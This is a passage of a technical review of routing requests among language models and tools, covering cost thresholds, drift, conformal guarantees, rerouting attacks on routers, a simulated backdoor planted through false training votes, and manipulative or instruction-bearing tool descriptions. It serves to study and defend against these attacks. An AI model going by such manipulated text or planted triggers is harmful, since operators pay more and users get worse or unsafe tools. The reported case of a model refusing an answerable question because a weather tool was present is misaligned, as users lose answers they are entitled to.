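| RouterEval | 77.8% | 78.8% | 87.2% |

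The cheaper-first rule directly addresses the diagnosed fault but accounts for only 0.2 to 1.5 points of the advantage. Most of the advantage comes from learning to rank and from a network that compares each model with the request.

The evidence for EquiRouter as a remedy is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. The savings are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the cheapest of 100 budgets that reached the target on the test requests. A tiny difference in score can also decide whether a router reaches the target. On RouterBench, EquiRouter's best average score was 0.8055, while a plain neural-network router that peaked at 0.8054 counted as never reaching it. When 60% of the data went to training instead of 40%, two older routers needed less money than EquiRouter on RouterBench, as did a clustering router on RouterEval.

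### How a threshold drifts

A threshold determines which scores count as high, but the share of requests that reach it depends on what people ask. Suppose 10% of simple requests and 80% of complex ones score above the threshold. With five simple requests for every two complex ones, the strong model gets

(5 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.80) / 7 = 30%

of all requests. If the mix shifts to one to one, it gets (0.10 + 0.80) / 2 = 45%. Nobody has changed the router. If the strong model costs 10 units and the weak one 1, the average cost rises from 3.7 to 5.05, an increase of 36%. (An attacker can cause the same rise deliberately by wording requests to score above the threshold.)

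*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this kind of drift in a system with four model tiers. A change in the mix of tasks raised the system's cost from 15.9% to 19.2% of the cost of always using the top tier.

*Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) describes holding the share of escalated requests constant by resetting the threshold from recent scores. To send 30% of requests to the strong model, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 30% of recent requests exceeded. This controls cost, but quality suffers. At the one-to-one mix, the new threshold might escalate only 4% of simple requests and 56% of complex ones, so 280 of every 500 complex requests would get the strong model instead of 400. An operator who holds either cost or quality fixed needs to monitor the other. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that overuse of an expensive model is easy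 to miss because quality still looks fine.

Escalation sometimes solves no additional tasks. In *Scrouting* (2026), a study of routing for coding agents, a threshold of 0.25 sent all 266 tasks to the cheapest model, which solved 159. Raising the threshold to 0.30 moved three tasks to a more expensive model, but the number solved stayed at 159. Higher thresholds cost more, but their effect on the number solved is uncertain because the study had no matching results for the tasks they moved.

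### One budget for many requests

A budget can also cover a series of requests, such as a month of use. The price of an answer depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance, so one long answer can use up the remaining money and end the service. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a fixed λ fails with such a budget.

In their example, a predictable model costs 4 units and solves 75% of tasks. A risky model solves every task and costs 1 unit four times out of five, but 9 units otherwise. The risky model solves more tasks and costs less on average, at 2.6 units, so it scores higher at every λ. The budget is 7.5 units, and the answer that exhausts it still counts. With one task left, the risky model is better. With three left, starting with the predictable model solves 2.55 tasks on average, against 2.44 for starting with the risky one, assuming the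 best choices afterwards. With eight or more left, starting with the risky model is better again, at 4.16 against 3.70, because the 4 units spent on the predictable model could pay for several cheap calls.

One router replaces the average cost in the score with a cautious estimate that the real cost should rarely exceed. It also raises the cost penalty, λ, after a call that exceeds its share of the budget and lowers it after a cheap one. At the tightest budget, 2.5 cents for 400 mathematics problems, it solved 216 on average, while the best of the other routers tested solved 101. The advantage nearly disappeared at the largest budgets.

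Qin and colleagues also compared their router with OpenRouter's automatic router on 844 programming problems. With a budget of about 81 cents, their router solved 682 and OpenRouter's cost-saving mode solved 372. But with $1.62, the cost-saving mode solved 732, more than their router solved at any budget. Failed calls to providers lowered their router's results at the larger budgets, and they tested each budget only once. They had also trained their router on 211 other problems, and its budget did not include the cost of those.

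### Why the cheapest setting that passes often fails

Operators often state their requirements as limits and then choose the cheapest setting that meets them. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on 19 groups of tasks from RouterBench. The routers could decline requests, so each set of limits included a maximum error rate on answered requests and a minimum share of requests to answer. The researchers built the routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen one on the rest.

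| Rule for approving a router | Cases in which it approved one | Approved routers that broke the contract in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that meets the limits | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Must clear each limit by 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Must clear each limit by 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| 5-point margin plus an allowance for sampling error | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Formal statistical test (Learn-then-Test with Holm's correction) | 78.4% | 0.1% |

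The requests did not shift between audit and test. The cheapest of the settings that pass the audit tends to be near a limit and may have passed by luck. The average breach was about three percentage points. Learned routers that read the request did no better, with 334 of 983 approvals ending in a breach.

The stricter rules in the table lose some approvals and also accept a somewhat higher price in exchange for a wider margin. A fixed margin of 10 points did almost as well on this data as the more elaborate methods and is much easier to apply.

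### Guarantees for cheaply routed requests

A conformal gate builds such a margin into the choice of cutoff. It is a small model that estimates whether a request is safe to send to the cheap model, with a cutoff chosen so that failures stay below a stated limit. Uddin and Bauer count a failure when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one would have been right. The rate they control is

V = P(failure | the request goes to the cheap model)

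and the guarantee is

P(V > α) ≤ δ

where α is the highest acceptable failure rate and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration data were misleading. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, at most one calibration in ten should produce a gate whose failure rate exceeds 20%.

The procedure for setting the cutoff uses a fresh sample of requests with known results. For each possible cutoff, it counts the failures among requests that would go to the cheap model and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true failure rate. It then chooses the lowest cutoff whose limit is at most α. Because it tests many cutoffs, one may pass by luck. A stricter version starts from the highest cutoff, works down until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

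Between Mixtral and GPT-4, the results were as follows.

| Questions | Limit α | Failure rate with everything sent to Mixtral | Ordinary tuned cutoff: share sent, failure rate | Conformal gate: share sent, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | 35.4% | 59.6%, 31.7% | 36.7%, 28.0% |
| MMLU | 20% | 21.6% | 92.6%, 19.6% | 90.3%, 19.1% |

The gate met both limits, but the limits are loose and the gate did only modestly better than using Mixtral for every question. Questions that both models get wrong don't count as failures, so the true error rate is higher than the failure rate.

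Certifying a tight limit on the failure rate takes a lot of data. For a 1% limit at δ = 0.1, the calibration sample must include at least 230 requests routed to the cheaper option, even if none of them fail, because 0.99²³⁰ is just under 0.1.

Other methods offer different guarantees. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) limits the error rate over all requests, not just those sent to the cheaper model. Its method used 12–19% less computation than random mixing at the same error rate. *RACER* (2026) limits the risk of misrouting by choosing a small set of models instead of one. A buyer should ask which requests a guaranteed rate covers.

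### How shift voids the guarantee

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration requests and future requests are as alike as random draws from the same population. A change in the mix is enough to break it. In the threshold example, 90% of simple requests and 20% of complex ones go to the weak model. Suppose it fails on 5% of those simple requests and 30% of those complex ones. At the five-to-two mix, its failure rate is

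(5 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.30) / (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) = 7.0%

At a ratio of one to one, the failure rate is 9.5%. A gate certified at 8% would now exceed its limit, though neither the models nor the gate had changed. Even before the shift, the complex requests failed 30% of the time, which the guarantee allowed because it covers only the average.

Guo and colleagues set a 5% limit on the share of substandard answers their system accepts. In their tests, the share rose from 4.2% to 5.4% under a new task mix and to 8.1% under a shift to a new domain. In an eight-week trial with weekly recalibration, it was 4.8%. They set the cutoff using only answers that were good enough, which controls how many good answers the system escalates, not how many substandard ones it accepts. The 5% limit is therefore not the conformal guarantee they present it as, and the 4.2% is only a measured result.

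The remedy is to recalibrate, which *CopRoute* (2026) advises doing whenever the requests or the pool change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls, suggests measuring the shift first. With a fixed threshold, its system exceeded a 2% limit once the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with no overlap, passed about 0.41. Other routers would need their own figure.

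### Weighting errors by severity

All these methods can count a misworded meeting note and an unauthorised bank transfer as one error each. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose adding the consequences to the score:

value = U − λ (C + Σ pₖLₖ)

U is the expected benefit of correct answers, C is the cost of model runs, retries and human review, pₖ is the probability of failure type k, and Lₖ is the damage that failure does. Suppose two routers each handle 1,000 requests. The first makes 20 errors in meeting notes, which cost $1 each. The second makes 10 errors, of which nine cost $1 each and one is a wrong transfer that costs $500. The second router is more accurate, but its errors cost $509 in total, compared with $20 for the first.

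Abbas and colleagues put a price on a harm only when they can defend that price. For severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, they set a hard limit, pₖ ≤ εₖ, so that no saving elsewhere can compensate for exceeding it. They also want the limits to hold for each affected group.

This is a proposal without experiments. The most similar tested method is in *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026), which considers the value at stake as well as the cheap method's uncertainty. Its budget adapted to a 2.5-fold surge in demand and did better than a router that was given the calendar. But the value at stake was that of recommendations, not the severity of harm.

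Hard limits on rare harms are also difficult to verify. By the same calculation as before, certifying a harm rate below 0.1% at δ = 0.1 takes at least 2,302 requests with no such harm, and the operator would need that many for each group the limit is meant to protect.

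## Testing against prompts written to mislead the router

A calibrated threshold works as intended only while new requests resemble those used to calibrate it. In a rerouting attack, someone deliberately breaks that condition by wording a request to change its route.

A router gives attackers a target besides the models in its pool. It has to be small, because an expensive router would use up the savings from routing, and it has to process text written by strangers. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that manipulated requests disrupted the routers far more than the models. The models mostly ignored the text the attacker had added. In a few cases they noted that part of the request was gibberish, then answered the question anyway. A rerouted request can therefore get an answer as good as before, or better, and nothing in the answer shows that the wrong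 model wrote it.

### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow the term "control plane" from computer networking for any system that decides how several language models handle a request. The operator of such a system has a policy about which model should get which request. The policy can be written as a rule P that a series of pairs (x₁, i₁), …, (x_q, i_q) either satisfies or breaks, where xⱼ is a request and iⱼ is the model that received it. If the strong model should get at most a share ε of requests, the rule is

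(1/q) Σ 1[iⱼ = strong] ≤ ε

where 1[·] counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Control plane integrity means that nobody can make the system break its rule by the way they write their requests. With ε = 0.3 and 1,000 requests, the strong model may handle 300. An attacker who pushes the number to 400 has succeeded, even if all 1,000 answers are correct.

An ordinary adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong output. A rerouting attack alters the input so that the router picks the wrong model, but the attacker may want the final answer to stay the same. A test that compares only final answers can therefore miss the attack, so an evaluator has to record which model received each request.

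A broken rule doesn't prove an attack. In the earlier threshold example, an innocent change in the mix of requests raised the strong model's share from 30% to 45%.

### What attackers want and what they know

Attackers usually want to reach the expensive model, either to run up the operator's bill or to get better answers than they paid for. In the earlier threshold example, where the strong model costs 10 units and the average request costs 3.7, charging 5 per request leaves the operator an average profit of 1.3. A user who always reaches the strong model pays 5 for answers that cost the operator 10. If these users send a fraction *a* of all requests, the average cost rises to 3.7 + 6.3*a*, and the profit is gone once *a* reaches about 21%.

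An attacker may try to lower the quality of answers, though few people want worse answers to their own questions. *RerouteGuard* assumes that this attacker intercepts and alters other people's requests. An attacker may also try to get a harmful request routed to a less safe model. *RerouteGuard* found that this is possible, and *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* reports that harmful requests can reach less safe models without any attack.

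Attackers also differ in what they can see:

- **Full knowledge.** The attacker has the router's parameters, as anyone does when the router is open source.
- **Scores only.** The attacker can see the score that the router gives a request.
- **A substitute.** The attacker has a different router and hopes that whatever fools it will fool the target too.
- **Queries only.** The attacker can send requests to the target and see what comes back, and may use the results to build a substitute.

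### Success rates on open-source routers

Most of the evidence comes from RouteLLM's four routers, which choose between a strong and a weak model. Shafran and colleagues set each router to send about half of ordinary requests to the strong model. They then added the same short text to every request and counted how many moved from the weak model to the strong one. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, attacked three of the four, and *RerouteGuard* covers all four.

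The table gives the share of requests that an attack moved to the strong model, but Lin and colleagues counted every simple request that reached it, including those that would have gone there without the attack.

| RouteLLM router | Full knowledge, three benchmarks (Shafran and colleagues) | Scores visible, GSM8K (*RerouteGuard*) | No access, GSM8K (*RerouteGuard*) | No access, chat questions (Lin and colleagues) |
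|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 90–100% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 30.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 78–100% | 99.2% | 62.8% | 37.4% |
| BERT, a small text classifier | 100% | 98.6% | 90.4% | not tested |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | 73–95% | 85.8% | 41.0% | 68.8% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the router almost always misleads it. Lin and colleagues also tried this attack on the language-model router and succeeded on 76.5% of requests according to their results table, though their introduction gives 72.77%.

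Results vary much more when the attacker has less access to the router. When Shafran and colleagues took text made for one router and used it on another, the average success rate fell from about 94% to 70%. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on the pair of routers. The "no access" results in *RerouteGuard* are probably too high for a real outsider, because the attacker's substitute routers were the same four that the researchers then attacked.

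Lin and colleagues conclude that the similarity-weighted router, which needs no training, is the most robust. The other two studies do not support this. In *RerouteGuard*, the attack without access raised that router's score by only about one percentage point on average, yet it moved 79.4% of requests. The scores must have been very close to the threshold for such a small increase to move so many requests. In Lin and colleagues' study, the average rise was 15 points, but only 30.2% of requests reached the strong model. How easily an attack works therefore seems to depend on where the threshold sits among the scores as well as on the router's design.

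Rerouting also improved the answers the attacker received when the two models differed widely in ability. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. In the main tests, which used a cheaper strong model, it rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. The 63–67% is higher than the 57% reported for the strong model alone, so rerouting cannot explain the whole rise unless the 100 test questions were easier than average.

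### Plain instructions mostly failed

The obvious attack is to tell the router that a request is complex. Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings of this instruction, and in most cases they worked poorly. With the matrix-factorisation router, they moved no requests up to the strong model and moved 31% to 100% of the strong model's requests down to the weak one. Among the exceptions, one wording moved at least 98% of requests up to the strong model on all three benchmarks when the router was the BERT classifier.

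These routers were trained to produce a score, not to follow instructions, so they process an instruction like any other text. A general chat model asked to choose from a list may well behave differently, but the experiment did not include one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* treats direct instructions to the router as a risk, which is sensible when the router is a chat model.

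### Commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues also tried 40 texts made for the RouteLLM routers on three commercial products in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Router | Sent to the strong model before the attack | Moved from the cheaper model to the strong one | Total cost of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | $0.13 before, $0.21–0.23 after |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | not given |
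| OpenRouter | 4% | all with 9 of the 40 texts, none with the others | $0.03 before, $0.25 with those nine |

The researchers call NotDiamond more robust than Unify, but it sent only 18% of its requests to the weak model, which left less for the attack to redirect. The attack raised the strong model's share by at most about four percentage points. A router that already uses the expensive model for most requests is a poor target for this attack, but it also saves little money. For OpenRouter, averaging over the 40 texts would hide the danger, because an attacker needs only one that works.

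Text made to mislead one router often fails on another. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a substitute router that combines several routers and imitates the target's choices, so the attacker needs no inside knowledge. The paper reports that the attack significantly increased the share of requests reaching expensive models on several open-source and commercial systems. It describes earlier attacks as ineffective against real systems whose workings are hidden, which fits the NotDiamond result but not the Unify result.

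Imitation is harder if the operator does not reveal which model answered. Charging one price for the whole pool helps hide this, but users still have an incentive to get expensive answers cheaply.

### Lowering quality is harder

In *RerouteGuard*, attacks that tried to send requests to the weak model succeeded less than 60% of the time in most tests. The exception was the matrix-factorisation router, where an attacker who could see the router's scores moved 94.8% of arithmetic questions to the weak model. The system's accuracy fell from 38% to 15.1%, almost as low as the weak model's own 14%.

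The attack often backfired against the language-model router. The weak model's share of requests fell from 50% to 32.5% on one benchmark and to 42.9% on another. Shafran and colleagues had the same problem with this router. They moved between 1% and 5% of requests to the weak model, and between 21% and 55% to the strong one.

The likely reason is that adding text makes a request look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants the strong model and hinders one who wants the weak model. *RerouteGuard* found that simple requests with the added text produced internal activity in the language-model router much more like that of ordinary complex requests than that of simple ones.

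### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a router learns from. RouteLLM learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote. Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker who plants a backdoor by submitting false votes on requests that contain a secret phrase. The router then learns to send any request with that phrase to the strong model.

| Router | Requests with the phrase that reached the strong model | Relative loss of routing accuracy on ordinary requests |
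|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0–1.3% | 0% |
| Matrix factorisation | 85.9% | 0.2% |
| Language model | 97.9% | 4.8% |

An operator who tested the matrix-factorisation router on ordinary requests would almost certainly miss the backdoor. The similarity-weighted router resisted it, according to Lin and colleagues because it has no trained parameters to corrupt. But it bases its choices on stored votes, so false votes that don't rely on a secret phrase might work better against it.

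The simulation altered training files directly and sent nothing to the real website. The false votes covered 10% of the simple requests, and an attacker would have to get the site to accept that many. The site also hides which models it is comparing, so the attacker would have to guess which answer came from the stronger model.

The risk grows if a router retrains on its own traffic. Anyone who can send requests and see where they go might then influence later versions, even without a public voting site. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* points out that the systems it reviewed all trained on fixed datasets, so none faced this risk. An operator who retrains should keep a set of trusted examples that users cannot influence and use it to compare each new version with the old one.

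### Measuring a router's exposure

Attack success rates need a control, because harmless changes move requests too. The most stable router in the earlier rewriting tests kept its route for only about 60% of rewrites. If an attack moves 30% of requests, an evaluator has to check how many a harmless change would also have moved. Shafran and colleagues ran such a control with text that they had not tuned to any router. This text moved 6% to 97% of requests, fewer than the tuned text in every case, so some of these routers are fragile even without a skilled attacker.

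The evaluator should also count moves up and moves down separately, since they can cancel out in the average. The threshold matters so much that the test should cover every setting the operator might use. The results are most useful as a cost per manipulated request, which the operator can compare with the profit on an ordinary request.

### Filtering out strange text

Early attack texts looked like nonsense, so an operator could try to block them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In one test by Shafran and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught 97% of manipulated arithmetic questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then produced attack texts with ordinary perplexity, and when the same filter was tested on one of these, it caught none of the manipulated questions. The new texts still rerouted between 51% and 100% of requests, depending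 on the router and benchmark.

*RerouteGuard* confirms the weakness using attack text written in normal sentences, none of which the perplexity filter caught. But the study set the filter's cutoff at the highest perplexity of any ordinary request, so it was bound to miss more than a stricter filter would. A majority vote among all four routers did not help either, because the same text usually misled most of them.

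Shafran and colleagues considered having a language model judge or paraphrase every request, but they thought the extra call would cost too much. Paraphrasing could also make the answers worse, and because it often changes a request's route, it would reroute honest users' requests too.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

The detector in *RerouteGuard* uses embeddings to compare a new request with four ordinary ones, and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest a different kind of text. This takes about 0.009 seconds. Its accuracy was between 99% and 100% on every benchmark and type of attack. The training and test sets contained different attack texts, but the same three methods produced both, so the result doesn't show how well the detector handles attacks produced by a new method.

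They also tested the detector against attackers who could adapt to it. Attackers who could see only scores never succeeded, while those with full knowledge succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, down from 86% to 99% without a detector. That lower rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try again for a few cents.

Even an accurate detector can block far more honest requests than attacks when attacks are rare. The study gives the average false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. If 10 of 10,000 requests are attacks and the detector catches all of them, a 2.5% false-alarm rate means it also blocks about 250 honest requests, so only one blocked request in 26 is an attack. Its accuracy on genuinely complex requests was 96%, which suggests that it would block people with hard questions, who benefit most from the strong model, more often than average. Shafran and colleagues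 mention an alternative for their own filter, which is to send suspicious requests to the weak model instead of refusing them. An attacker who wanted the strong model still gains nothing, and an honest user at least gets an answer.

Detectors can also fail under distribution shift. A simpler version, which judged each request by itself, worked well on open-ended questions like those in its training data but flagged more than 85% of ordinary requests on MMLU and GSM8K. Operators should therefore measure false alarms on kinds of requests absent from the detector's training data.

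### Monitoring individual users

An operator can also look for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often and raise the threshold for them. If 30% of ordinary requests go to the strong model, the chance that all of a typical user's first ten requests do is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But some honest users ask only complex questions. If 80% of those go to the strong model, as in the earlier threshold example, a rule that raised the threshold for anyone whose first ten requests all went there would penalise 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of these users.

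Shafran and colleagues note a more basic weakness. An attacker can open a new account for every request, which leaves no history to examine. The method is therefore most useful where accounts are expensive or tied to a verified customer.

Capping the share of requests that go to the strong model protects the budget, but an attack then lowers the quality of other users' answers. Suppose the cap is 30% of 1,000 requests and an attacker sends 100 requests that all score near the top. Only 200 strong-model places remain for the other 900 requests, so honest users' share falls from 30% to about 22%.

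### Keeping untrusted text out of the decision

The most thorough defence is to choose the route without reading the user's text. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends relying on trusted information that the application controls, such as which product feature sent the request. This may reduce accuracy less than expected. In Lee's comparison, a table with one model per task type captured most of the possible gain from perfect routing, although that estimate was probably too high. The approach doesn't suit a general chat service, where every request arrives through the same text box and the router has to read the text to identify the task.

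*Linguistic Firewall* (2026) makes a similar case for multi-agent systems, where the untrusted text includes agents' or tools' descriptions of themselves. It argues that the router still reads such text even when it is marked as untrusted, and proposes routing that does not interpret language.

A compromise is to let the router read the text but limit what it can do. *ROPE* (2026), a defence for AI agents, uses a router to adjust how strictly the system guards each value passed to a tool, starting from defaults that its designers have audited. With the strongest router, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.6% to 5.8% for three cheaper ones. When the router could tighten the defaults but not loosen them, the success rate fell to zero for all four. The agents also got less useful work done, with utility scores without attacks falling from 20.0–23.3 to 15.0–18.3 for the cheaper routers.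 The attacks in this test were fixed in advance, but the limit should also hold against adaptive ones, because even a completely fooled router cannot make the system less strict than its defaults.

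## Routing to tools and switching models during a task

The attacks in the previous section come from the person who writes the request. When an AI agent chooses among tools, it also reads text from the tools' providers, who benefit when it picks their tools.

### How an agent chooses a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. As Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) explain in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, the agent receives a server name, a tool name, a description and a list of parameters (the inputs the tool accepts), but never the tool's code.

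*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model usually chooses a tool. A search program first retrieves a shortlist of tools whose descriptions resemble the request. It puts their names, descriptions and parameters into the model's prompt, and the model either picks one to call or answers without a tool.

| Step | Counterpart in algorithm selection | Main difference |
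|---|---|---|
| Retrieving candidates | Choosing the pool | The pool changes with every request and depends on descriptions instead of past results |
| Reading names and descriptions | Computing features | SATzilla's designers chose what to measure, while a tool's provider writes its description |
| Calling a tool | Running a solver | A bad solver wastes time, but a tool may send a payment that no backup can undo |
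| Calling nothing | None, since a selector always runs something | The right choice may be to answer directly or to decline |

The second row matters most. In the notation of the basic formula, the agent picks

r(x) = argmaxᵢ q̂(x, dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the provider's text about tool i. A SAT selector learns from measured runtimes, so a solver's author can raise its predicted performance only by making it faster. An agent usually has no record of how well tool i works. Its provider can therefore raise q̂ by rewriting dᵢ and leave the tool as it was.

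### Wording, order and provider names

The cleanest way to measure this is to offer the model tools that do the same thing. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the model two copies of the tool needed for each of 258 requests from a tool-calling benchmark. They edited one copy's description and ran every request with the copies in both orders. The table gives the share of cases in which the model used each copy correctly. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because a model could use both copies.

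| Claim added to one copy | GPT-4.1: edited, original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited, original |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective function and agents should call it whenever possible | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| It is actively maintained | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
| Google developed it | 66.7%, 46.5% | 37.4%, 37.6% |
| Six edits combined | 75.6%, 6.2% | 69.6%, 6.2% |

Naming a famous company helped with only one of the two models, but the order of the tools had a large effect on both. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second.

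Blankenstein and colleagues studied real tools instead of copies. They formed ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services, and gave seven models 100 requests per group, rotating the order. Their measure of bias is

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is tool i's share of the picks. It is 0 when the picks are even and 0.8 when one tool gets them all. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37 for preferring particular tools, and between 0.17 and 0.50 for preferring particular positions in the list. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description resembled the request, but the measured features explained less than 40% of the variation.

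Some of the rest may come from training. When the researchers trained a small model further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider that people often write about may therefore have an advantage that editing the descriptions would not remove.

More recent models have similar biases. Li and colleagues tested five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by changing one field of a tool's listing at a time. Changing the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool's "to" parameter was renamed "recipient_id", the models picked that tool over an unchanged rival only 1% to 10% of the time. When it was renamed "receiver", they picked it 35% to 51% of the time. "recipient_id" probably suggests an account number instead of an email address. Such differences are common in practice, since 169 real listings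 named "send_email" had 78 different sets of parameters. Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters were the least important field, but they scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, not their names.

A large enough difference between the tools overrides these habits. When the request asked to copy a second recipient and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

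### When praise beats suitability

Bias among equivalent tools is mostly unfair to providers, but bias toward a worse tool also harms the user. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested for this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and fixed the main hypotheses before collecting data. Combining four kinds of praise, none with a checkable fact, raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On three kinds of task that Wang had held out, the share rose by 35 points for nano and 31 for mini.

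Praise never led either model to pick a tool that lacked the required region or language, but it made both more likely to pick a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the job. Nano picked such tools 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. For a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, because Wang separated numeric limits from the other kinds only after seeing the data, and the numeric cases covered four kinds of task for nano and two for mini.

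When the listings were identical, order again had a large effect, with the first tool's share about 72 points higher for both models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool in an earlier exploratory experiment, but nearly always picked the first in some of the two-tool tests by Li and colleagues. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the set-up, so an operator can't rely on one fixed correction, and randomising the order is safer.

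### Hostile descriptions and the defences tried

A malicious provider can also exploit tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists preference manipulation, in which an attacker writes a tool's listing so that agents choose it over safer alternatives. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a description can also carry hidden instructions to the model, and a tool can change after approval because MCP has no way to lock its description to the version someone reviewed.

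Defences that rely on the model have a poor record. In Wang's exploratory tests, warning models that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of the five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the advertised tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five, though they usually still picked it more often than its competitors. Wang also describes two attacks from earlier research. One used attractive but valid tool descriptions and worked despite defences in the prompt. The other defeated the existing methods of prevention and detection.

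Changing what the model reads works better. Wang showed the tools' limits, such as a maximum file size, as structured fields instead of prose. When the descriptions included praise for the tools, nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time with prose and 75% with fields. Using fields and removing the praise raised this to 88%. But keeping the prose and removing only the praise gave 84%, so most of the benefit comes from removing the praise. Fields also need checking, because providers can enter false information in them as easily as in prose.

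Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list every tool able to do the job, then picked one at random. The average of the two bias measures fell from 0.380 to 0.094. Nearly every tool on the lists was suitable, although the small model missed 11% of the suitable ones. Choosing at random limits what a manipulative provider can gain, since one of five listed tools gets about a fifth of the calls however well its provider advertises it, though a provider could still register several copies. Random choice also ignores real differences in quality.

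Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of each tool's past performance, kept by a trusted third party or a group of agents. Agents could then choose tools using measured results that providers can't rewrite, as algorithm selection has always done. Nobody has tested this at scale. Until such records exist, an operator can keep a copy of each approved tool description, review any change to it, and rerun a few test calls to catch tools whose behaviour changes while their descriptions stay the same.

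### Needless calls and missing tools

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models 2,250 tasks, a third of them easy enough to solve without tools. The models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks.

Telling a model that tools are expensive reduces the calls it needs as well as those it doesn't. With one four-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 17 points per call saved on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity before it answers, much as the prefill router did, worked better. It predicted whether the model would fail without a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Its AUROC was at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. Using its prediction to start the model's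 answer with a sentence for or against calling a tool cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

Sometimes a request needs a tool that the agent lacks. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests this with pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent can do and one that it should decline. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. Across 17 models, the average score was 46% overall and 67% on pairs that tested for insufficient tools, the highest of eight categories. Scores in that category ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models completed the feasible task in one of these pairs, they always declined the other. Recent models therefore seem fairly good at detecting a missing tool. The average score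 was much lower, at 28%, on pairs that tested for conflicting evidence.

A tool can also make a model less accurate without being called. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 general-knowledge questions, both without tools and with a tool that covered a related subject but could not answer the question. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. In one example, it correctly named an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected.

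An irrelevant tool can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't call it, whereas in algorithm selection an unused solver cannot slow down the one that runs. Flash-Lite would score well on a test that checks only whether the agent avoided an irrelevant tool, so the test should also grade the final answer. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, but it also stopped some calls that the models needed to make.

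### How large tool sets affect the choice

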